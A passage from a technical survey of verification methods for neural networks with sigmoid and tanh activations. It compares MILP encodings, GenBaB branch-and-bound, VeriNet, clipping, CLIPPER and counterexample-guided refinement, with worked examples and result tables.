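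Their backward step repeats the rebuilding that BReach-MILP does once. It computes a box of possible predecessors, rebuilds the bounds over that box, and solves again. A smaller box gives tighter bounds, which can shrink the box further. It stops after ten rounds or when a round reduces the box's volume by less than about 1%. This is closer to adaptive splitting than OVERT's original loop, because the solver's results determine where the next bounds go. But it only narrows the region around the states of interest, and does not look for the curves whose error is preventing the proof.

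Proving that a system reaches its goal requires a different kind of backward set, one containing only states that are certain to reach the goal. This set must therefore lie inside the true backward set. The method proposes candidate boxes and accepts one only if a forward analysis proves that every state in it reaches the goal.

### Smooth controllers in the later tools

None of these three later MILP methods accepts a controller with smooth activations together with nonlinear physics. BReach-MILP requires piecewise-linear activations when the physics is nonlinear. When the physics is linear, Rober and colleagues allow sigmoid and tanh controllers, but they replace the whole network with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per output. OvertPoly and the 2026 method both assume ReLU activations.

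Because of this restriction, Akinwande and colleagues changed one of OvertPoly's own tests. The original controller in an aircraft-orientation benchmark uses sigmoid units, so they trained a ReLU network with twice as many neurons per hidden layer to replace it. On this version, OVERTVerify exceeded the three-hour limit with MILPs spanning just three steps. OvertPoly stayed below the limit at 20 steps, although its sets were several orders of magnitude looser than OVERTVerify's. The result shows how both tools handle six state variables, but not how they handle sigmoid curves.

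OVERT can bound tanh, and the network encodings from earlier sections would work with those bounds, so the obstacle is not one of principle. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) do include smooth controllers in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*. A hybrid zonotope is a set described by linear equations in continuous and binary variables, and it can represent any finite union of polytopes. The paper encloses the graph of tanh in a chain of polytopes, using either OVERT's bounds or an error band of constant height. With four polytopes, both methods need four binary variables per neuron. OVERT's bounds need 16 continuous variables and ten equations, compared with 12 and nine for the band, but they are usually tighter.

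The construction gives every neuron in a layer the same enclosure, over a range that covers all their pre-activations. For ReLU this loses no accuracy, because the encoding is exact over any range. For tanh it gives neurons with narrow intervals looser bounds than necessary, as reusing an old partition for a smaller box does.

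## Splitting activation intervals during branch-and-bound

GenBaB, unlike the MILP tools described so far, starts with two lines per curve and splits a pre-activation interval only when the bound on the output is too weak to settle the claim. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, designed it for sigmoid, tanh and other curved functions, and it is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. It bounds each subproblem by linear bound propagation, which is mostly matrix multiplication, so it needs no MILP solver.

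### Bounding the output with two lines per neuron

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and replaces each output with one of that neuron's two lines. It uses the upper line if the weight is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. The result is linear in the pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer earlier, so the verifier can collect terms and repeat the step. At the inputs it arrives at

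f(x) ≤ A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ + k for every x in the box.

If the box is centred at x⁰ and extends by ε in every direction, the largest value of the right-hand side is ΣAᵢx⁰ᵢ + εΣ|Aᵢ| + k, which can be calculated without a search.

The four-neuron tanh network from the section on output error shows the steps. It has f = 2c − d, with c = tanh(a + 0.5b) and d = tanh(a − 0.5b), where a = tanh(x₁), b = tanh(x₂) and both inputs lie in [−π/2, π/2]. The pre-activations of c and d lie in [−1.376, 1.376]. In f, the weight of c is positive and that of d is negative, so the verifier needs an upper line for c and a lower line for d:

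c ≤ 0.359(a + 0.5b) + 0.406

d ≥ 0.717(a − 0.5b) − 0.107.

Substituting both cancels the terms in a and gives f ≤ 0.717b + 0.919. Replacing b with its tangent at π/2 gives f ≤ 0.114x₂ + 1.398, which is at most 1.58. The MILP with three pieces per neuron reached the same bound only after a full search. The true maximum is 1.45.

The slopes in this example were chosen to make the bound as low as possible. Any other tangent that touches the curve between 0.59 and 1.376 would also have been valid, because it stays above tanh on the whole interval. α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes with gradient steps, and it can stop at any time because every valid line gives a valid bound. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, reduce the choice to one number per line. A tangent to the sigmoid with slope m touches the curve at z = ±arcosh(1/(2m)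 − 1), with plus for an upper line and minus for a lower one. The slope therefore determines the whole line, and the verifier only has to keep m within the range valid for the neuron's interval.

### One round of GenBaB

GenBaB first runs linear bound propagation on the whole problem and starts splitting only if that fails. It keeps a pool of unsettled subproblems, each of which is a list of pre-activation intervals for all neurons. One round has five steps:

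1. Take a subproblem from the pool.
2. Choose a neuron, with interval [l, u], and a split point p inside the interval.
3. Make two copies of the subproblem, one with [l, p] for that neuron and one with [p, u], and compute new lines for the neuron in each.
4. Propagate the lines to get a new bound on the output for each copy.
5. Discard a copy if its bound proves the claim, and otherwise return it to the pool.

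The claim holds once the pool is empty. If the time limit comes first, the answer is "unknown".

Suppose we want to prove f ≤ 1.5 for the four-neuron network. The first bound, 1.58, is too weak. Where f reaches its maximum, the pre-activation of d is close to zero, and the lower line for d is about 0.10 below the curve. The upper line for c is only 0.015 above its curve there, so splitting d at zero helps most. The lower line for d becomes the chord 0.640z on [0, 1.376] and the tangent y = z on [−1.376, 0]. The two halves get bounds of 1.49 and 1.45, which proves the claim. The best MILP in the earlier comparison used 16 pieces and gave a bound of 1.54, which is too weak to prove it.

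Splitting c at zero instead would have left the bound at 1.58 in the upper half, so the result depends on choosing the right neuron to split. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that refining S-shaped curves too aggressively can create more cases than a verifier can handle, and proposes using false counterexamples to guide the refinement.

Running a full propagation for every candidate split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the effect of each one. For each neuron, it computes new bounding lines for both halves of the interval. It then skips the remaining propagation back to the inputs by using linear bounds on that neuron's pre-activation that it stored during the first propagation. This gives an approximate new output bound for each half.

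Narrowing an interval tightens the lines that bound the neuron, but propagation still maximizes the resulting bound over the whole input box, including inputs that belong to the other half. Suppose propagation gives an upper bound of 1.4 − 0.1z for the half with z ≥ 0. If z can fall to −1 elsewhere in the box, the maximum is 1.5. Since z is never negative in this half, adding 0.1z keeps the bound valid there and lowers its maximum to 1.4. The factor 0.1 is a Lagrange multiplier. α,β-CROWN tunes these multipliers, the β in its name, together with the slopes of the lines.

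This procedure suits a GPU, which performs the same operation on many sets of numbers at once. All subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in intervals, lines and multipliers, so GenBaB can bound a large batch in one pass. According to Shi and colleagues, the pool stays in ordinary memory, and each subproblem on the GPU uses about as much memory as one run of the network. They ran every experiment on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

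### A table of split points

For a ReLU neuron, zero is the only sensible split point. A sigmoid or tanh neuron can be split anywhere, and the middle of the interval is often a poor choice. Shi and colleagues look for the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two halves:

∫ from l to p of (U₁(z) − L₁(z)) dz + ∫ from p to u of (U₂(z) − L₂(z)) dz,

where U₁ and L₁ are the lines on [l, p], and U₂ and L₂ those on [p, u].

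For tanh on [0, 4], a single pair of lines encloses an area of 1.86 if the upper line is tangent to the curve at the midpoint. Splitting the interval at the midpoint reduces the area to 0.59. The best split, at about 1.28, reduces it to 0.34, because the curve bends mostly on the left and is almost flat beyond 2.

GenBaB does this optimisation before the search. It computes the best split point for every interval within [−5, 5] whose endpoints are multiples of 0.01, about half a million in total, and stores the results in a 4 MB table. During verification it looks up the interval closest to the neuron's own, and if that entry gives no valid split point, it splits at the midpoint. Building the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 for tanh, which is short if the verifier then spends up to 300 seconds on each of a hundred images. Shi and colleagues build one table per network, but for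 a plain sigmoid network the entries depend only on the sigmoid and the rule for drawing lines, so one table could in principle serve many networks.

Adaptive splitting therefore also does some work in advance. The table fixes where GenBaB splits a given interval, but GenBaB chooses which neurons to split, and how often, during the search. A neuron that is never selected keeps its two bounding lines throughout. An important neuron can be split repeatedly, and GenBaB looks up a new split point for each half that it splits again.

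Like OVERT's area criterion, the table does not account for the effect on the output. In the four-neuron example, only the lower line of d affected the bound, but the table weights both lines equally.

### VeriNet

Splitting S-shaped units is older than GenBaB. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) presented VeriNet, which supports ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Its bounding method works forwards through the network and keeps one linear expression in the inputs for each neuron, computed as if every earlier neuron lay on its lower line. It also records how much each earlier neuron could change that expression by lying on its upper line instead.

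These records also show which neuron to split. VeriNet adds up how much each neuron loosens the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bounds on the scores of the wrong labels that are still possible, and it splits the neuron with the largest total. The split point is the p for which

σ(p) = [σ(l) + σ(u)] / 2,

so each half covers the same range of outputs. On [0, 4], this puts the split for tanh at 0.55, and the lines then enclose an area of 0.80, more than with a split in the middle. On an interval centred on zero, VeriNet's rule and the middle coincide.

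In every round, VeriNet uses an LP solver to look for an input that satisfies the linear bounds and might get a wrong label. If no such input exists for any wrong label, the subproblem is verified. Otherwise VeriNet runs the input through the real network. If the network labels it correctly, VeriNet uses a gradient search from that input to look for a real counterexample nearby, and it splits a neuron only if this search also fails. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that the method is complete for ReLU networks, but for sigmoid and tanh they claim only soundness.

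They tested the S-shaped units on handwritten-digit networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, where VeriNet proved robustness for significantly more images than DeepPoly, a method without splitting. They attributed the difference mainly to VeriNet's tighter bounding lines, so the experiment is stronger evidence for choosing those lines well than for splitting.

### Intervals that stay fixed

After a split, VeriNet recomputes the bounds of all later layers. GenBaB changes only the interval of the neuron it has just split, and keeps the other intervals even if the split has made some of their values impossible.

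In the first section, a single split at t = 0 proved f ≤ 1.15 for the toy network with output σ(t) + σ(−t) by narrowing the intervals of both neurons. GenBaB splits the neurons separately. If it splits the first neuron at zero, the half with t ≤ 0 gets a bound of 1.142, which is below 1.15. In the half with t ≥ 0, the second neuron's pre-activation, −t, can only lie in [−4, 0], but GenBaB still uses the lines for [−4, 4], and the bound stays at 1.20. GenBaB therefore has to split the second neuron in this half too, so the proof ends with three subproblems instead of two.

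Failing to recompute intervals after a split can loosen the bounds more in a deeper network, because splitting an early neuron could narrow the intervals of many later neurons. In the four-neuron network, splitting b at x₂ = 0 leaves the bound at 1.58 in the half with x₂ ≥ 0. If the verifier also recomputed the interval for d, that bound would drop to 1.50.

Developers accept this loss because recomputing is slow. Bounding the output takes one backward pass, but recomputing the intervals for the hidden layers takes a pass for every neuron concerned. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives the example of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, for which a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. With a limit of 300 seconds, a verifier that handled subproblems one at a time would process only 30.

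Their own method, now also part of α,β-CROWN, recovers some of the lost tightness for less computation. It turns each split into a linear constraint on the inputs, using the stored linear bounds on the neuron's pre-activation. It can then use the constraint in two ways:

- *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying the constraint, and evaluates the stored bounds of every neuron over the new box. In the example with three hidden layers, this step takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.
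- *Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself and finds the highest and lowest values of the stored bounds that are compatible with it. It takes longer, so in large networks the verifier applies it only to selected neurons.

In the toy network, relaxed clipping does not shrink the box, because the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 still allows x₁ = −2 when x₂ = 2. Complete clipping finds the exact interval [−4, 0] for the second neuron, and one split is again enough.

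Complete clipping solves small linear programs with its own GPU routine instead of a general solver. For a single constraint, the problem reduces to choosing one multiplier, and the best value is at one of a short list of breakpoints. Zhou and colleagues compared the routine with Gurobi, a commercial solver, which they stopped after ten iterations. The routine took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

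Clipping works with any split point and any activation function. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this on vision transformers, image classifiers that contain products, quotients and exponentials. Clipping raised the share of verified instances from 59% to 61% and cut the average time per verified instance from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds. They do not report a separate result for plain sigmoid or tanh networks, so the gain there may differ.

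### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues' main test of GenBaB uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The goal is to prove, for each image, that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 cannot alter the predicted label. They trained the networks to resist such changes, then removed all images for which simple linear bound propagation already gave a proof or an attack found a counterexample. They kept the first 100 remaining images for each network and set a limit of 300 seconds per image.

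The table shows how many of the 100 images each version verified. A 4×100 network has four layers of 100 neurons. The first column gives results for tuned lines without splitting. The second version also splits intervals at the midpoint, choosing neurons with a rule that Bunel and colleagues designed for ReLU networks. The third replaces that rule with GenBaB's own, and the last also uses the table of split points.

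| Network | No splitting | Middle splits, older rule | Middle splits, new rule | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting roughly doubled the number of verified images on the two 4×100 networks, but added only four images on the six-layer tanh network. Most of the gain comes from the choice of which neuron to split. On the sigmoid 6×100 network, splitting with the older rule for choosing neurons verified one more image than no splitting, and the new rule added another 19. Optimising the split points never added more than one image on these networks. It helped more with GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, where it raised the count on the 4×100 network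 from 74 to 82. A sigmoid or tanh verifier could therefore split every interval at its midpoint and still verify almost as many images.

The filtering removed the easy images, so these figures don't measure the share of all photographs that GenBaB can verify. They also don't show how close GenBaB comes to the best possible result, since some of the remaining claims may be false even though the attack found no counterexample. Comparisons between networks are unreliable too, because each network has its own set of 100 images.

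Splitting also helped with larger changes to the image. At a radius of 8/255, it raised the count from 16 to 37 on the sigmoid 4×100 network and from 11 to 19 on the tanh network.

Shi and colleagues tested eight existing sigmoid and tanh networks on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without filtering the images. On six of the networks, splitting increased the number of verified images by between one and nine. It added none on a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, where the count stayed at 62, or on a tanh network with six such layers, where it stayed at 65. Attacks found counterexamples for only 8 and 6 images respectively, so about 30 claims remained open on each of these two networks. Shi and colleagues explain that the initial bounds on these images were typically too loose for splitting to close the gap, possibly because the networks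 had not been trained to be robust. The fixed intervals probably contribute, since splits in early layers cannot tighten loose intervals in later layers.

The same experiment included VeriNet on six of the eight networks. The sizes are the same for both activation functions, but the radii differ.

| Network | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 65 | 62 | 71 |
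| Sigmoid 6×200 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 31 | 65 | 65 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 30 | 72 | 78 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 16 | 58 | 59 |

On the tanh networks, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified at least twice as many images as VeriNet, so most of its lead there comes from tighter initial bounds rather than better splitting.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition. In the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, its developers still name GenBaB as the component that handles general nonlinear functions. The ranking covers the whole tool, so it does not measure GenBaB's contribution. The developers also use a MILP formulation for smaller networks, with intervals from linear bound propagation, so the two approaches can coexist in one verifier.

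### Splitting several neurons at once

Each GenBaB split replaces one subproblem with two, so a search that needs many neurons to be narrow at the same time can grow quickly. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, limits this growth with joint splits. It samples the network to find a narrow central interval for each of p chosen neurons, then divides each neuron's interval into a part below, a central part and a part above. It splits the second neuron only where the first is in its central interval, the third only where the first two are, and so on. Each neuron adds two subproblems, and a last one has all p neurons in their central intervals, for a total of at most 2p + 1. Splitting every neuron independently would give 3ᵖ subproblems, which for five neurons is 243 compared with at most 11.

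The central subproblem has tight lines for all p neurons. The other subproblems may still have loose lines, because each confines only some of the neurons. The method therefore works best if most inputs fall into the central subproblem, so it places the intervals by sampling.

### Adaptive splitting in closed-loop systems

The later OVERT-based tools could not combine a sigmoid or tanh controller with nonlinear physics. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) removes this restriction by replacing the MILP with linear bound propagation. Like OvertPoly, its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses the physics between piecewise-linear bounds on a grid. It then relaxes each enclosure to one linear upper and one linear lower bound, so a GPU can propagate bounds through the physics and the controller together over several time steps.

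If the result is too loose, CLIPPER can split the pre-activation interval of a neuron in the controller or the range of a state variable at some time step. Splitting a state variable's range tightens the bounds on every part of the physics that uses the variable, because each half needs to cover only part of the grid. CLIPPER chooses a split by using gradients to estimate how much each one would improve the bound. It cuts neuron intervals in the middle and state ranges at the grid line nearest to the middle. The grid is a fixed partition, but which parts of it are used depends on the search.

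The table gives running times in seconds for the four systems that the MILP tools support.

| Problem | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Cruise control, 50 steps | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| TORA, 20 steps | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| Car, 50 steps | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 |

The MILP tools cannot handle eight of the 12 problems in the full benchmark set, seven of them because the controller does not use ReLU units. CLIPPER accepts all 12 and solved ten. It proved six claims and computed reachable sets for four systems whose claims are false. It failed on a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

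It is unclear how much of this speed comes from splitting. Akinwande and colleagues found that, after 96 subproblems, splitting at intermediate time steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting box. They did not test CLIPPER without neuron splits, so the gain over the MILP tools may come mostly from the faster bounds.

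## Refining the piecewise-linear model after a false counterexample

A verifier can also combine the two approaches, keeping a piecewise-linear model like OVERT's but adding pieces only where a failed proof shows the need. It repeats four steps:

1. Give a coarse model, with few pieces per curve, to a solver and ask for a violation of the claim.
2. If the model contains no violation, report that the claim holds.
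3. Otherwise, run the real network on the violation's input. If the real output also breaks the claim, report a true counterexample.
4. If it does not, find the neurons whose assigned output lies off the curve, add pieces there, and solve again.

This loop comes from hardware and software verification, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Each new piece is added to a single model that covers the whole input box, whereas a GenBaB split applies only within its own subproblem.

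### One step width for every sigmoid

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) replaces each sigmoid with a staircase of boxes. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a box p wide and p/4 tall can contain any stretch of the curve of width p. One more box covers each tail. After a false counterexample, the tool divides p by a fixed factor and starts again. The steps shrink everywhere on every neuron, so the counterexample does not affect where the tool refines the model.

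The test network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. Refinement started at p = 0.5 and divided p by 1.1 after each false counterexample. The first solve proved that the prediction stays within ±0.6 metres. Proving ±0.575 took 11 solves and about six seconds, with p down to 0.19. For ±0.55 the loop found a real violation, so the proved bound is within 0.025 metres of the tightest possible bound.

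Starting with narrow steps would have been far slower. For the easy claim of ±0.65 metres, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. This is partly because the steps are flat, so their error shrinks only in proportion to their width. At p = 0.5 each box is 0.125 tall, while a chord over the same width stays within 0.003 of the sigmoid.

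Pulina and Tacchella also used false counterexamples to improve the network. They added one to the training data, with the correct position from a simulator, and could then prove a bound of ±0.4 metres for the retrained network. For ten networks retrained with a random extra point instead, the bounds were between ±0.47 and ±0.6 metres. These results do not verify the original network, and Pulina and Tacchella warn that retraining can also make previously provable bounds unprovable.

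Schwartz and colleagues suggest a similar loop for their method, which would increase the total number of pieces after each failure. Their knapsack allocation would then determine where the new pieces go, again without using the counterexample.

### Why two segments are enough

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let the false counterexample decide where the new pieces go. Suppose the solver has assigned a neuron the pre-activation p and an output q above σ(p). They add an upper bound that passes through the curve at p:

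h(z) = σ(p) + β(z − p) for z ≤ p, and σ(p) + γ(z − p) for z > p.

Since h(p) = σ(p) < q, the constraint y ≤ h(z) excludes the point (p, q). The remaining step is to find slopes β and γ that keep h on or above the curve.

For the sigmoid, β = 0 and γ = 1/4 always work. The curve's slope is always between 0 and 1/4, so the curve stays at or below the height σ(p) to the left of p, and at or below the line of slope 1/4 to the right. If q is below the curve, the new constraint is a lower bound and the two slopes swap, so two segments can exclude any false point.

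One segment is sometimes not enough, because a straight line that lies above the whole curve also lies above all its chords and so cannot exclude a point between the curve and a chord. A bound with a kink at p can exclude such a point, but the solver then has to treat z ≤ p and z > p as separate cases, typically with a binary variable.

Flat and steepest slopes give loose bounds, so Wu and colleagues choose each slope according to how the curve bends on that side of p:

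| Curve between p and the end of the interval | New upper bound (q above the curve) | New lower bound (q below the curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Chord from p to the end | Tangent at p |
| Concave | Tangent at p | Chord from p to the end |
| Contains the inflection point | Slope from a formula | Slope from a formula |

The chords and tangents are the tightest valid lines through that point on the curve. The formula's slopes are valid but can be looser than necessary, and a numerical search could tighten them. If both sides use the tangent, h is a single straight line and needs no case distinction.

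### The toy network again

The toy network's output, f = σ(t) + σ(−t), always equals 1. The proof that f ≤ 1.15 starts with the upper line 0.145z + 0.600 for each sigmoid and caps each sigmoid's output at σ(4) = 0.982.

The first solve gives a maximum of 1.20. Suppose the solver returns t = 0, with both neurons at 0.600 instead of 0.5. Each neuron gets a new upper bound through (0, 0.5), with slope 0.12 on the left and 0.25 on the right. The second solve gives 1.165 at t = 2.63, with outputs of 0.982 and 0.183 where the true values are 0.933 and 0.067. New bounds through those two points on the curve, drawn as tightly as possible, remove this violation. But the third solve gives 1.165 again, at the mirror-image point t = −2.63. After a third refinement the maximum is 1.098, which proves the claim.

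Each neuron now has one extra straight line and two kinks, at 0 and −2.63, that each need a binary variable. The model has four binaries, while the eight-piece partition from the section on encodings needs 14 in the incremental form. A full search with that partition gives a tighter bound, 1.023, but verifying this claim does not require a bound that tight.

### How many neurons to refine in each round

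Refining one neuron is enough to exclude a given false counterexample, but the solver may then return a nearly identical one. Refining every neuron that is off its curve can add hundreds of case distinctions at once. Wu and colleagues compromise by adding at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubling the limit each round after that. Their algorithm does not rank the neurons by how far they are from their curves.

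The experiment compared six settings on ten handwritten-digit problems and ten CIFAR-10 problems. When the limit grew by a factor of 1.5 per round, the verifier solved all ten digit problems with a starting limit of 10 bounds, but only seven with a starting limit of 50. On CIFAR-10, it solved nine or ten problems with every setting. These results can show that an overly large first round does harm on some problems, but the samples are too small to identify the best setting.

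Two theorems show that each refinement keeps every true behaviour of the network in the model and removes the false counterexample that prompted it. The loop is therefore sound, meaning it reports a proof only if the claim holds. Neither theorem puts a limit on the number of refinement rounds.

### Experiments with image generators

Wu and colleagues wanted to verify classifiers against changes such as fog or shearing, which a simple box of pixel values cannot describe. They trained a generator network to produce altered versions of an image and attached it to the classifier. The input box then limits the generator's few control variables, and the box's half-width δ sets the maximum strength of the alteration. The generator's output layer has one sigmoid per pixel value, 784 for digits and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and the remaining hidden units in the combined network are ReLUs.

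They used Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks, as the solver. For each of 100 images, they raised δ in steps of 0.02 until a proof failed, allowing 20 minutes per attempt. The baseline used the same solver and searched over the ReLUs, but kept two fixed lines per sigmoid. Refinement increased the average provable δ by 5% to 13% on each of the ten pairs of generator and classifier. It took between 0.6 and 4.5 rounds on average. The proofs at the largest provable δ took 2 to 18 times as long as the baseline's, although they were for harder claims.

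Wu and colleagues also tested fixed pieces on the six digit pairs, giving every sigmoid upper and lower bounds with two or three evenly spaced pieces from the start. The table shows the average provable δ.

| Generator and classifier | Two fixed lines | Two pieces from the start | Three pieces from the start | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
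| 1 and 2 | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.150 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.122 |

On five of the six pairs, adding pieces made the results worse, presumably because the solver ran out of time on the larger model. The test is somewhat unfair to fixed partitions, since OVERT places its breakpoints where they reduce the error most. But better placement would not reduce the number of pieces the solver has to consider across 784 sigmoids.

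### A count that cannot be right

Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary sigmoid classifiers of handwritten digits. For these, they took their first model from PRIMA, a verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly, and allowed 30 minutes per image. The last column gives the number of images for which Shi and colleagues attacked the same networks and found no counterexample.

| Sigmoid network | PRIMA | PRIMA with refinement | Left possible by attacks |
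|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 93 |
| 9×100 | 57 | 96 | 92 |
| 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 99 |
| Convolutional | 56 | 63 | 97 |

A sound verifier cannot prove robustness for an image that has a counterexample, so at least four of the 96 proofs on the 9×100 network must be wrong. Shi and colleagues mark the result as not fully valid but do not identify the cause. The theorems don't rule out a programming error, an invalid starting bound or rounding in the solver. Refinement also added far more images on this network (39) than on the others (between 7 and 13). The counts for the other three networks stay below the limits, but the same software produced them, which makes them weaker evidence.

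Wu and colleagues ran their method after α,β-CROWN, which could not yet split sigmoids, on the sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition. α,β-CROWN proved 29 of the 35 problems for which an attack found no counterexample, and refinement proved one more. In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN never used its full five minutes on any of these problems. Its sigmoid bounds were fixed, so it had no way to use the remaining time.

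### Refined MILPs in general optimisation

Optimisation researchers use the same loop for mixed-integer nonlinear programs, which are MILPs with added nonlinear functions. Burlacu, Geißler and Schewe (2019), in *Solving mixed-integer nonlinear programmes using adaptively refined mixed-integer linear programmes*, enclose each nonlinear function in piecewise-linear bounds, solve the resulting MILP, refine the bounds and solve again. They prove that this converges for a wide range of problems. According to the preprint, *Solving Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs using Adaptively Refined Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2017), the functions only have to be continuous on bounded domains, and there must be a routine that finds their maxima there. The sigmoid and tanh meet both conditions.

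Nagarajan, Lu and colleagues (2017) developed a related algorithm for products of variables, like those in the car's equations of motion. It tightens the range of each variable as far as it can before solving the problem, then refines the partitions adaptively. The equivalent in a network verifier would be to recompute the pre-activation intervals between rounds.

These methods usually aim for an optimum within a chosen tolerance. *Advances in MINLP to Identify Energy-efficient Distillation Configurations* (2020), for example, refines a piecewise relaxation until it has proved near-optimality, instead of using spatial branch-and-bound. A network verifier can do the same with little extra computation. Each MILP gives an upper bound on the output, and running the real network on the MILP's solution gives a value that the output can reach. The true maximum lies between the two, so the verifier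 can stop when they are close enough.

### The cost of starting again

Each round normally begins a new search, and the solver repeats much of its earlier work. If every solve takes twice as long as the one before, all the earlier solves together take less time than the last. If solving time grows more slowly, they can together take longer than the last. In Pulina and Tacchella's experiment, making the steps ten times narrower multiplied the solving time by about 230. If the time grows steadily at that rate, dividing p by 1.1 makes each solve about 1.25 times as long as the previous one, and a long series of earlier solves takes about four times as long as the last. Larger refinements avoid this but may add many more pieces than the proof needs.

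A solver could avoid some of the repetition by reusing the conflicts it recorded in earlier rounds, as it can between queries with a fixed partition. The conflicts stay valid if the verifier keeps the old kinks when it adds new ones, because refinement then only removes behaviours from the model. This doesn't work with a uniform step width, because dividing p by 1.1 moves nearly all the boundaries. Most MILP solvers accept new constraints during a search but not new variables, so they could add a straight tangent without restarting but would have to restart to add a kink that needs its own binary variable.

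A kink adds work in every part of the search, even where its neuron doesn't matter. The loop therefore works best when a few pieces rule out many false counterexamples. If each region of the input box needs pieces on different neurons, the model can grow until it is as large as a fixed partition.

### When the loop may not end

For a piecewise-linear network, the number of refinement rounds is limited. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts from relaxed units and, after each false counterexample, makes some of the units involved exact. Once all units are exact, no false counterexamples remain, so there can be at most as many rounds as units. A piecewise-linear model of a sigmoid never becomes exact, so a verifier can go on refining it indefinitely.

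The loop still ends if the claim holds with a positive margin, provided the solver uses exact arithmetic and the new bounds are never steeper than the curve at its steepest point. For the sigmoid, a bound through the curve at p is then at most r/4 away from the curve at a distance r from p. The neuron therefore cannot be off by more than τ in the same direction at another point within 4τ of p, so only finitely many errors of that size can occur in its interval. If τ is small enough, the weighted sum from the section on output error shows that a violation requires some neuron to be off by more than τ. The doubling limit eventually allows the loop to refine every neuron that is off its curve, so these errors stop after finitely many rounds and the loop ends. The number of rounds may still be far too large in practice.

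If the true maximum output equals the claimed bound c, as with f ≤ 1 in the toy network, the loop can run forever. The same can happen with a false claim if the solver is allowed to return any input that violates the claim in the piecewise-linear model, because it could repeatedly return inputs whose real output is just below c. Having the solver maximize the model's output prevents this, because as the approximation errors shrink, the real output at the returned input approaches the true maximum, which is above c.

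In practice, solvers allow small violations of their constraints, often around one part in a million. Once a neuron's assigned output is that close to the curve, adding a new linear piece may not exclude it, and the solver can return the same point again. The verifier then has to stop and return "unknown".

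## How many pieces or splits a given accuracy needs

A verifier with a fixed partition must set the number of pieces before it is clear which of them the proof will need. The curvature of the activation function determines how many pieces a given error requires, so the verifier can calculate the size of its model in advance. The number of splits an adaptive verifier needs is harder to predict because it also depends on the claim being verified.

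### Counting the pieces

A standard theorem on interpolation, which *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (2015) uses in its error analysis, gives the exact error of a secant. Between breakpoints a and b, the secant differs from the function f at z by

½ |f″(ξ)| (z − a)(b − z)

for some point ξ between a and b. The product (z − a)(b − z) is largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4 for a piece of width h. If the curvature hardly changes over the piece, the largest error is therefore about h²|f″|/8.

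To keep this error at e, a piece near z should have width √(8e/|f″(z)|). Narrow pieces go where the curve bends and wide ones where it is nearly straight. Adding up the number of pieces per unit of length gives

n ≈ (1/√(8e)) ∫ √|f″(z)| dz.

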